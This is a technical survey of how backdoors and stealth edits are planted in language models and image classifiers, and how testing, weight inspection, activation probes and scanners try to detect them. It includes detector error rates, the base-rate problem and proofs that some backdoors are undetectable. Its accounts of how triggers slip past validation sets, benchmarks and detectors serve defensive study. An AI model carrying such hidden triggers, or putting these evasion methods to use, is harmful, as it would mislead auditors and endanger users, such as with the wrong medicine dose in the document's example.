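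Sutton and colleagues inserted stealth attacks one at a time into the language models Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. In one series, they made the triggers by adding random typing errors to 500 prompts from each of two datasets. In two others, they used 300 prompts per dataset and put an unexpected sentence in front of each, either a random one from Wikipedia or a misspelt stock phrase. Other misspelt versions of the same prompt rarely activated the attack's detector, and the model's perplexity on similar prompts hardly changed.

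These trials measured how selective the triggers were, not how many attacks passed a fixed secret validation set, so one can't combine their results with the 13 of 20 or 20 of 20 from the image networks. The researchers also discarded any trigger that the correctly spelt prompt would have activated. Testing the ordinary wording of the question could therefore never have exposed the attack.

### Whether suitable triggers exist

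The 2021 theorems assume that for every point on a certain sphere in feature space, some input has features close to that point. This is a strong assumption, because many networks set a large share of their feature coordinates to exactly zero, and some combinations of the rest may not be reachable from any input. The image experiments made the search easier by treating pixel values as real numbers, although image files usually store whole numbers. The researchers did not study the effect of rounding the pixel values or of the numerical precision of the weights.

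Text is even more restrictive than images because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly, so there may be no prompt with a particular feature vector. Sutton and colleagues avoid assuming that one exists by starting from real prompts and measuring the intrinsic dimension of the triggers those prompts produce. This gives the selectivity bound with the roles of trigger and test prompt exchanged.

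All the models in these trials date from 2024 or earlier, and the image networks are tiny by current standards. The mathematics doesn't depend on a model's age, but the success rates depend on its feature vectors, its spare neurons and the triggers that a tamperer can reach. The trials show that secret validation sets can miss tampering, but not how often this would happen with a current model.

### How many random tests

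A tester can leave geometry aside and ask how often the hidden response appears. If it appears on a random question with probability $p$, then $m$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^m$. For 95 percent confidence of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 5 percent, which takes

$$m\approx\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

tests.

| Share of questions with the hidden response | Random tests for 95% confidence | Chance that 10,000 tests find it |
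|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001% |

At one question per second, three million tests take 35 days on a single machine and three billion take 95 years. In layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, the selectivity bound means that any trigger can fire on at most about 0.07 percent of Wikipedia texts, and most would fire on far fewer, so a tester would need at least 4,300 texts.

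If the model samples its words at random, $p$ also includes the chance that it gives the hidden response when the trigger is present. If it does so only half the time, finding the response takes twice as many tests as it would if the trigger always worked.

The questions must be new and independent of the trigger. Repeating the same list adds almost nothing, because a deterministic model will give the same answers. The pharmacy should therefore draw fresh questions after it receives the model, so that a tamperer can't have prepared for them. Each new round then adds to the evidence from earlier rounds.

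The calculation also holds only for the distribution of the test questions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested with little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test questions but in 10 percent of real ones, and the model's response to it does the maximum harm each time. Srivastava's lower bound implies that, after 10,000 random tests, any method of estimating the real-world risk has a worst case in which its average error is at least 2.3 percentage points. Deliberate tampering can widen the gap between testing and real use, because the tamperer can send the trigger at will.

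### What targeted tests add

Srivastava proves a limit on how much a tester can gain by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The proof assumes that triggers are placed at random, so that every question has the same probability $p$ of being one. Until a question hits a trigger, the answers carry no information about where the triggers are, so the probability of a hit within $m$ questions is at most $mp$, however the tester chooses them. A 95 percent chance of a hit therefore takes at least $0.95/p$ questions, about a third of the number needed for random testing.

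Targeted tests are useful because real tamperers have aims. Someone who wants the pharmacy's model to recommend a dangerous dose will probably attach that response to a question about a medicine. If the pharmacy sells 2,000 medicines, it can ask for the maximum dose of each in 20 wordings, which makes 40,000 questions. A hidden response to the plain question about one medicine might appear only once in a million customer questions, but the pharmacy is certain to find it if its tests include the exact wording of that question and the standing instructions that precede it.

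Such a list would miss a misspelt trigger. A question of 60 letters has about 1.1 million versions with two wrong letters, and the pharmacy would have to test them all for every medicine. It can still add samples of misspelt questions, long messages and questions that follow an unrelated sentence, which cover the kinds of trigger in the language-model trials. These samples make it more likely that testing will find a trigger, but they don't guarantee it.

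Statistical methods for rare failures offer limited help in detecting tampering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs of probability $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$, where plain sampling would take too many samples. Its estimator divides the rare event into a series of more likely steps, each requiring a higher score than the last. For example, a probability of one in a billion could become nine steps of one in ten. This works if the score rises as inputs get closer to the failure. A detector that outputs exactly zero below its threshold gives no such signal, and the tester also has to know which harmful output to look for.

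Forecasting has the same weakness. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst case among up to 90,000 later ones. Its better method had an average log-scale error of 1.3 to 2.3 with 100 test queries and 1.2 to 1.5 with 1,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts after randomly splitting 7,725 queries, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so many of the "unseen" queries were probably rewordings of ones in the test set. Both methods extrapolate from the riskiest responses in a sample. This suits failures that become gradually rarer, but a planted response to one input leaves the rest of the distribution unchanged.

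### What a clean benchmark score means

A benchmark score can reveal broad damage. It would probably expose a long series of careless edits, and perhaps a replaced neuron that the network needed, but it reveals very little about a change aimed at one question.

Sutton and colleagues ran more benchmarks on the three edited versions of GPT-J from their science test. The edits were harmless but worked the same way as a stealth attack. On short tests of arithmetic problems, sentence completion and pronoun puzzles, all three edited models matched the original's scores to four decimal places. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the score went from 12.56 to 12.6 percent, with a standard error of 0.3 points. GPT-J gets only 3 percent of the arithmetic problems right, so an unchanged score there is weak evidence even about its general ability.

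The trigger could go unnoticed even if it were one of the benchmark's own questions. In a test of 10,000 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 0.01 points, a thirtieth of that standard error. If the benchmark is public, the tamperer can also read the questions in advance.

The pharmacy learns more from the same questions if it compares the outputs one by one. If the software reports the probability of each word, the pharmacy can record these numbers for the original model and set a tolerance just above the rounding differences between machines. Replacing a neuron slightly changes the probabilities for many ordinary inputs, even where the chosen words and the overall score stay the same. The comparison could expose this change without the trigger, but not an added neuron that stays at exactly zero on every test.

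## Inspecting weights and activations for tampering

A planted neuron can stay inactive through every test, but its weights are still in the file. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to all of a model's weights as well as its answers, can look for them. How much the auditor can find out depends on what else they have. With only the suspect model, they have to judge whether some part of it looks odd compared with the rest. With labelled examples of tampered and clean models, they can train a detector. With a reference model, which is a trusted copy or the declared base model, they can examine only what changed.

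The results also depend on how the tamperer changed the model. A stealth edit alters only a few neurons, whereas training on poisoned examples usually spreads small changes over many weights, and the model may memorise some of the examples. Most detection methods were developed for backdoors made by training, and several rely on traces that a stealth edit doesn't leave.

### Why a narrow edit can show in the weights

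With feature vectors scaled to length 1, a detector neuron outputs zero until the cosine between its input and its trigger reaches $1-\theta$. On the trigger itself the cosine is 1, so the response is $\theta$ times the length of the neuron's input weights, or 1/200 of that length for $\theta=0.005$. This response multiplies the output vector that changes the model's answer. The length of the input weights times the length of the output vector must therefore be 200 times the size of the desired change, while a neuron without a threshold needs a product only as large as the change. A smaller $\theta$, which limits the response to a narrower cap around the trigger, requires larger weights.

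Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, prove a related bound for the neurons of current language models. Such a neuron has two input weight vectors, $g$ and $u$, and an output vector $v$. It takes the inner product of the feature vector $h$ with each of the input vectors, passes one of the results through a function that never increases its absolute value, and multiplies the two. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. If a single neuron has to change the feature vector by an amount $S$, then

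$$\|g\|\,\|u\|\,\|v\| \;\ge\; \frac{S}{\|h\|^2}.$$

Ordinary neurons satisfy the same inequality, so an edited neuron stands out only if its $S$ is unusually large. There is some reason to expect a large $S$, because thousands of neurons normally contribute to the choice of the next word, and a planted neuron has to override their combined effect almost alone. The paper extends the bound to hidden responses of several words, under further conditions on what each edited neuron contributes.

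The direction of the weights can also reveal an edit. To force a particular word, a neuron's output vector has to point towards the vector that represents that word in the model's last step. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates, about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer. If all these directions were random, the probability that any output vector in a layer has a cosine of 0.12 or more with any token would be below 0.06 percent, by the bound for random directions in the first section. A cosine that would be unremarkable in three dimensions would therefore stand out in 4,096. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which hides a trigger from a validation set but can make the planted response easier to see. Trained neurons don't point in random directions, however, and many promote particular words as part of their normal work, so the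 auditor has to compare a suspicious neuron with ordinary neurons rather than with random vectors.

### With the suspect model alone

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a frontier language model can find a narrow edit without a clean copy for comparison. They used 103 unedited public models and 114 edited ones. They made each edited model by changing fewer than ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B or Gemma-4-31B-IT. They made 19 versions for each pairing of an original model with one of two kinds of trigger, and these versions differ mainly in the settings of the edit.

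In each session, the auditor, either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, had up to two hours to inspect and run one complete model. The auditor did not know the trigger or the hidden response and had no hint about where to look.

| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
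| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely reported tampering in a clean model, but neither was much help in confirming that a model was clean. Astra never called any model clean. Opus 5.5 called 41 percent of the edited models clean, so a clean verdict from it cuts the odds of tampering by only a little more than half.

In an earlier pilot, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model and recovered the planted text, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. In a parallel session on the unedited copy, it wrongly attributed an attention sink to tampering. Attention sinks, in which a few tokens attract a large share of the model's attention, are common in language models. Clean models contain enough such quirks to mislead an auditor with nothing to compare them against.

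Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the input that activates the hidden response. Older versions search for an input that forces a chosen output, so the auditor has to know the output or try many candidates. This works for image classifiers with ten classes but is much harder for language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in one competition on language models, the searches found only about 16 percent of the triggers, roughly what randomly chosen sentences achieved.

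Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by making the model reproduce its training data. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples its output under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these outputs and places each one in front of ordinary prompts. It then looks for three signs that a fragment is the trigger: the model's attention largely separates the fragment from the rest of the prompt, the model's next words become unusually predictable, and its output differs greatly from what it writes without the fragment.

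The scanner can succeed without the exact trigger, because backdoors trained into a model often respond to approximate versions of it. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News reports no false positives on 13 clean ones. The second result is limited evidence of a low false positive rate, since a detector that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

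The method assumes that the backdoor has a fixed trigger and came from training examples that the model memorised. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they applied the scanner to one of their own trained backdoors. A stealth edit uses no poisoned examples, so the scanner has none to recover. Approximate triggers are also unlikely to work, because other misspelt versions of a trigger prompt rarely activated the edits that Sutton and colleagues tested.

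### With labelled examples of tampering

Zeng and colleagues also built a reusable detector that uses logistic regression to turn five measurements of a single layer into a probability of tampering. Two came from a language model's analysis of the edits: the combined size of a neuron's three weight vectors, and how consistently those vectors rank among the largest or smallest in the layer. The other three came from the mathematics of the edit and describe the neuron with the longest output vector: the length of that vector, how closely it points towards a single token, and how closely the neuron's two input vectors match in direction.

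The detector works without a clean copy of the suspect model, but it needs labelled examples. The researchers fitted it to 151 of their 217 models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 percent) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent).

Narrow edits tend to leave a mark, but many clean models have similar ones. The combined-size measurement flagged 29 of the edited models but also 14 of the clean ones, so neurons with extreme weights are common in untampered models and size alone would have been a poor guide. The direction of the output vector was more selective, flagging 27 edited models and 3 clean ones.

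With so few test models, the 95 percent interval runs from 77 to 98 percent for the detection rate and from 2 to 26 percent for the false positive rate. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent. The researchers split the set at random, so many edited test models had near-duplicates among the training examples. The clean set also includes only one unedited original of each of the three base models. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising the base models. A stricter test would leave out every version of one base model during fitting and then check whether the detector still worked on those versions.

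Zeng and colleagues also tested the detector only on edits made with the paper's own method, not on edits designed to evade it. The 91.4 percent detection rate is therefore for a tamperer who does not try to avoid detection.

Classifiers have scored higher on backdoors made by training, under similarly favourable conditions. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examines LoRA adapters, small sets of matrices added to a model to adjust it without changing its original weights. The researchers summarised each adapter in 20 numbers and trained a logistic regression on labelled examples. It classified every test adapter correctly for three base models with two to three billion weights each.

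Khilar points out that this took 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In other work that Khilar cites, such a classifier ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one 100 percent of the time for models with 1.5 billion weights, but 65 percent of the time for models with seven billion. Guessing would give 50 percent. The thresholds that worked for one model also didn't work for another.

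The US intelligence research agency IARPA saw the same decline in TrojAI, its multi-year programme on hidden backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), says that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set, but that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Detectors often failed when teams moved them from one kind of AI to another, such as from images to text. The report calls traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's language models because there are too many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas.

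TrojAI also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. If a detector flags a natural trojan, the model has a real fault, but this isn't evidence that someone tampered with it.

### Activation probes

An activation probe is a simple, usually linear classifier that reads a model's feature vectors while the model runs. It needs examples of the two conditions it has to tell apart, such as prompts with and without the trigger.

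When researchers know the trigger, probes and similar classifiers can work extremely well. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with one billion and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It splits the feature vectors into many components and uses them to distinguish triggered prompts from controls with a near-perfect score. But the components that best reveal the trigger may not control the response, so switching them off may leave the backdoor working.

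Probes are easy to overrate in high-dimensional spaces. With 4,096 coordinates, a probe can usually fit about 4,000 training prompts perfectly even if the labels are meaningless, so only its performance on new prompts is evidence that it works.

The more serious difficulty is that an auditor doesn't know the trigger. Researchers showed in 2024 that simple classifiers could detect when a model trained to misbehave on a trigger was about to do so. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which they consider unrealistic. Haselhorst and colleagues say that these methods require either an assumption about the trigger's form or labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

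If the neuron planted by a stealth edit outputs exactly zero on a prompt, every feature vector in the model is the same as it would be without that neuron, so no probe can find a difference on that prompt. Probes are therefore more useful as alarms during operation, when a real trigger may arrive.

Other alarms monitor the model's output. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags a response when the model generates more than ten tokens in a row with over 99 percent confidence in each. In most of its tests on models with backdoors trained into them, it caught nearly all the planted responses and raised few false alarms. A wrong dose from the pharmacy's model could be only two or three tokens long, which is too short to trigger that rule.

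### With a reference model

If the pharmacy has an exact copy of the original model, it can subtract the original weights from those of the model it is checking. The edit of one neuron in Llama 3 8B described earlier would then appear as 8,192 changed numbers among eight billion, and the auditor could notice it without statistics.

The comparison is harder when the redistributor has also made legitimate changes, because fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights to shrink the file can alter every weight. Zeng and colleagues still recommend comparing the suspect model with its declared base, because legitimate changes are broad, while their own edits change a few weight vectors by a large amount. The detection rates above come from tests without a reference model, so they don't show how much this comparison would help.

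When a backdoor is trained into a model, the planted behaviour is part of the fine-tuning, so the auditor has to work out what the fine-tuning taught the model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on Qwen3.5-4B. They trained five backdoors, one of them in two ways. One made the model bring up whales after a certain string, and another made it comply with harmful requests. They also trained a second version of each, designed to hide from some of the methods, which made 12 settings in all.

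Their best method subtracts the base weights and finds the directions in which the changed matrices write most strongly into the feature vector. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of words using a "lens", a matrix estimated from the base model that predicts how a direction in a middle layer will affect the output. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word that revealed the backdoor ranked in the top ten of about 72,600 candidates. In the other setting, the best such word ranked 20th. For the whale backdoor, "whale" came first, followed by words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s".

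The researchers trained a control model for each backdoor to check whether the method had detected the backdoor itself or only the subject of the training data. Each control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Whale words ranked 2,099th for the whale control, so in that case the method had detected the planted behaviour. For one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked first, but they also ranked second for its control, so the method had detected only that fine-tuning had affected refusals.

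These rankings measure how well a method points to a known answer, not whether a model has been tampered with. The researchers picked the revealing words from what each backdoored model wrote when triggered, which a real auditor can't do. The ranking has no threshold for calling a model tampered with, so it has no false positive rate. An auditor would have to read the list and decide whether "whale" was suspicious, and a model fine-tuned for a marine museum would probably produce the same word.

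Some changes hid a backdoor from comparisons of weights, and others hid it from comparisons of activations and outputs. No method in the study withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both families. Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of their training data, and the researchers did not test whether the comparison still works when that share is small.

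Khilar's method looks for the trigger rather than the response, scoring each token by how strongly the change in the early layers acts on it. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model have a correlation of 0.78, so the raw scores are nearly useless. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from at least five clean fine-tunes. With this correction, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million weights each.

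Tamperers who knew the statistic could evade it without weakening the backdoor. The trace it detected in the weights was also separate from the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time.

A comparison also becomes more useful if the auditor knows what the update was supposed to do. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language-model reviewer a one-page summary of the change in weights and a short brief describing the intended update. The backdoor made generated code send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the hidden change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When the brief permitted that address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models.

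In Bulut's results, detection depended heavily on the form of the change. The reviewer found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters and none of 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address. When it instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, it found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut used a model with 270 million weights, apart from a small check on one with a billion, and did not test a tamperer who knew the method.

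Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations without needing the suspect model's true base model. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's feature vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but sees no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger it. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the difference on triggered prompts was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level. On near-miss prompts it was 3.7 standard deviations above, which could still lead an auditor towards the right topic.

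This method assumes that the auditor's prompts include one close to the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, some deliberately placed near the triggers. One attempt to train a backdoor to evade the method also weakened the backdoor. A stealth edit may evade it without such training, because the edit is designed not to affect prompts that are merely close to the trigger, so only the trigger itself would produce a disagreement.

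### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Suppose tamperers have altered 100 of the 100,000 models on a public site. At the rates Zeng and colleagues measured, their detector would flag about 91 of the 100 altered models and 9,668 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about one in 107 flagged models would be an altered one.

The detector would still be informative, because a flag raises the probability of tampering from 0.1 to 0.9 percent and no flag lowers it to about 0.0095 percent. But an auditor who rejected every flagged model would discard more than 100 clean models for each tampered one.

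The same calculation gives somewhat better results for the other detectors. The last column is for an auditor who already has grounds for suspicion, such as unexplained differences in the model's answers, and who puts the probability of tampering at one in ten before the scan.

| Detector | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flagged models that are tampered with, if 1 in 1,000 is | The same, if 1 in 10 is |
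|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements (Zeng and colleagues) | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 0.9% | 51% |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 (Zeng and colleagues) | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 2.8% | 76% |
| Review of the weight change (Bulut) | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 3.7% | 81% |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 7.0% | 89% |

The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because Bulut tested a different kind of tampering on a much smaller model, and Astra's figure depends on a single false alarm.

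Suppose one model in 1,000 has been tampered with, and a detector catches 91 percent of the tampered models. For at least half of the models it flags to be tampered with, it can wrongly flag at most about one clean model in 1,100. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector meets this limit, researchers would have to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The largest clean set in these studies has 320 models.

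A second method can help sort the flagged models if its errors are independent of the first method's. Two statistics computed from the same weights may both flag the same harmless oddity. After a weight scan, comparing activations is less likely to repeat a mistake than computing another statistic from the weights.

An auditor can also test what the detector found. If a method identifies a likely trigger for a trained backdoor, adding that word to ordinary prompts may be enough to set off the hidden response. A suspected stealth edit is harder to confirm because switching off the suspect neuron would change nothing on ordinary prompts, as with many harmless spare neurons. Without the trigger, the auditor has to judge the neuron by the words its output vector would make the model produce.

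## When inspection is proved to fail

The detectors described so far miss some tampered models. Better ones will probably catch more, but researchers have proved that no practical detector can do much better than guessing for certain kinds of tampering. One proof applies to any classifier, but only if the auditor can't read the weights. The others cover particular kinds of network, and most rely on unproved assumptions about which problems computers can't solve quickly. In most of them, the tamperer also trained the model, so there is no clean original to compare it with.

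### Three meanings of "undetectable"

A change is undetectable in the weakest sense if a given test set doesn't reveal it. The stealth attacks that passed a secret validation set were undetectable in this sense, although other tests or inspecting the weights might have exposed them.

Computational undetectability means that no efficient algorithm can tell tampered models from clean ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Computational undetectability therefore rules out even efficient detectors that nobody has invented yet, but not an exhaustive search through exponentially many possibilities. Statistical undetectability rules out every detector, even one with unlimited time.

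The two stronger meanings can be defined exactly using a test. An honest process produces clean models, and a dishonest one produces tampered models. An auditor receives one model and decides whether to flag it. The auditor's advantage is the share of tampered models they would flag minus the share of clean ones. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The largest advantage that any detector can have is the total variation distance between the two processes. For processes $P$ and $Q$ with a countable set of outcomes, it is

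$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

A fair coin lands heads 50 percent of the time, and a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The probabilities of heads differ by 0.1, as do those of tails, so the distance is 0.1. After a single toss, the best strategy is to call the coin biased if it lands heads and fair if it lands tails. If both coins are equally likely, this is right 55 percent of the time, and more computing power cannot improve on it. After 100 tosses, the distance is about 0.69, and the best strategy is right 84 percent of the time.

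An auditor with one model has only one sample from either the clean or the tampered distribution. If the total variation distance between those distributions is 0.05, a detector that flags 1 percent of clean models can flag at most 6 percent of tampered ones. A computationally undetectable backdoor may have a much larger distance, provided that finding the difference would take too long.

### The 2022 theorems

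Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first formal definitions and proofs for undetectable backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The key works on any input, whereas a stealth edit changes the response to one chosen input.

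Their black-box theorem applies to every classifier. An auditor who can submit inputs and see the answers, but can't read the weights or use the secret key, has no feasible way to find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help an outsider make a new one, for the same reason that seeing signed documents doesn't help a forger sign another. The guarantee doesn't cover an auditor with the weights, who might notice the part of the model that checks the signature.

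The white-box theorems cover an auditor who has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. They apply to only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer. One is random Fourier features, in which a fixed random layer feeds a trained linear classifier. The other is a network of simple threshold neurons with random weights. In both cases the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An efficient detector for the first kind would solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and an efficient detector for the second would solve sparse PCA, explained below.

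Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a hypothetical training method that produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. They conclude that if someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, they could produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the two kinds of classifier apart.

One of these constructions hides a backdoor in a random-Fourier-features model, but the key gives the firm no power that a capable outsider lacks. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

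### A weak signal among many coordinates

Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) looks for a direction of high variance that involves only a few of the coordinates. As a detection problem, it asks whether such a direction exists at all. The detector receives $t$ independent samples, each a list of $d$ numbers, and has to decide between two explanations:

$$y\sim\mathcal N(0,\,I_d)\qquad\text{or}\qquad y\sim\mathcal N(0,\,I_d+\theta\,vv^{\top}).$$

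Under the first explanation, every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1. Under the second, the samples have a small extra variance $\theta$ along a hidden direction $v$ of length 1, which has only $k$ non-zero coordinates.

Anyone who knew $v$ could project the samples onto it and check whether the variance was above 1. Without $v$, the detector has to find which coordinates carry the signal. If 100 out of 10,000 do, there are more than $10^{241}$ possible sets. The data contain enough evidence for a search through all of them to succeed if $\theta$ is not too small. Ordinary PCA is fast but can fail, because in many dimensions noise alone produces directions with high variance, which hide the real one.

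The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm keeps a constant advantage as $d$ grows, provided $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and $\theta$ is well below $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$. This is unproven, and the main evidence for it is a link to the planted clique problem. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a network know each other, and the task is to detect whether someone has secretly added a group in which everybody knows everybody else. Among 10,000 people, the largest such group that arises by chance has only about 20 members, so an exhaustive search would clearly reveal a hidden group of 60. But known efficient methods need groups of roughly $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ or more. An efficient algorithm for sparse PCA in the hard range could also be used to find hidden groups that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can find.

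### Tampered image classifiers

The 2022 theorem based on sparse PCA required random weights, so it didn't apply to an already trained network. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the idea to trained image classifiers whose last stage consists of fully connected layers. Adding a trigger pattern to any picture makes the tampered classifier assign it the class the tamperer picked.

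Trained weights have no known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the tampered model with a reference made by adding random noise to some of the clean model's weights. The tampered model has the same kind of noise plus a weak sparse signal. An efficient detector that could tell the two apart could also be used to solve a sparse PCA problem that is assumed to be infeasible, because one could disguise the problem's samples as weights and use the detector's output as the answer.

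The theorem therefore compares the tampered model with a noise-added clean model, not with the original weights. An auditor who has the original weights can subtract them and see that somebody changed the file. But the auditor can't efficiently determine whether the change is only noise or noise with a hidden signal. If a redistributor claims to have passed on a model unaltered, any change is reason enough to reject the model.

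The choice of reference also matters when there is no original to compare with. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must not flag the reference, because it behaves like the clean model and contains no planted trigger. This is reasonable for a public website that has to accept all harmless models. A cautious buyer could disagree, since honest publishers rarely have a reason to add random noise to part of a finished classifier. A detector that could detect such noise would flag both the reference and the tampered model, so it would have no advantage under the paper's definition, but it could still protect the buyer.

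The experiments used three networks on three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The researchers repeated each of the nine combinations ten times and tried three existing detectors. The last column of the table gives the advantage of whichever detector did best.

| Data and network | Accuracy, noise-added reference | Accuracy, tampered model | Trigger success | Best detector's advantage |
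|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 0.10 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 0.20 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.50 |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.20 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 0.10 |
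| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 0.20 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 0.50 |

Trigger success was above 93 percent in every CIFAR-10 combination but much lower in most of the others. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their individual results range from 0.2 to 9.1 points when measured against the original classifiers.

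The average advantage over all detectors and combinations was 0.12, about what chance would produce. The advantage is the absolute difference between two rates, each based on ten models, so even a detector that flagged 30 percent of all models at random would show an average advantage of about 0.16. One of the three detectors was uninformative in most combinations because it flagged either every model or none. Ten models of each kind are also too few to rule out a moderately useful detector.

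Accuracy would probably have been a better detector than any of the three. On SVHN, the reference ResNet-18s averaged 94.3 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the tampered versions averaged 85.2 percent with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. An auditor who knew the expected score could have flagged many of the tampered models with an ordinary benchmark. Measuring accuracy is efficient, so under the theorem this gap should shrink as the layers get wider, but it was still large for the ConvNet and ResNet-18 at the sizes tested. The vision transformers are more worrying because their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.2 points.

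The proof requires the added noise to leave the prediction unchanged wherever the clean model is confident enough. In practice, the noise changed some predictions, and the reference agreed with the clean model on 97.17 to 99.97 percent of the test images.

### A guarantee against every algorithm

Bogdanov and colleagues proved the strongest of these results in July 2026. It limits every detector, however much time it has, and covers networks with many layers. The network must meet three conditions:

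- The first layer is a matrix of random, normally distributed numbers that training leaves unchanged. It compresses $n$ input numbers to a much smaller number $m$.
- The later layers together are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs always lies between fixed multiples of the distance between the corresponding inputs.
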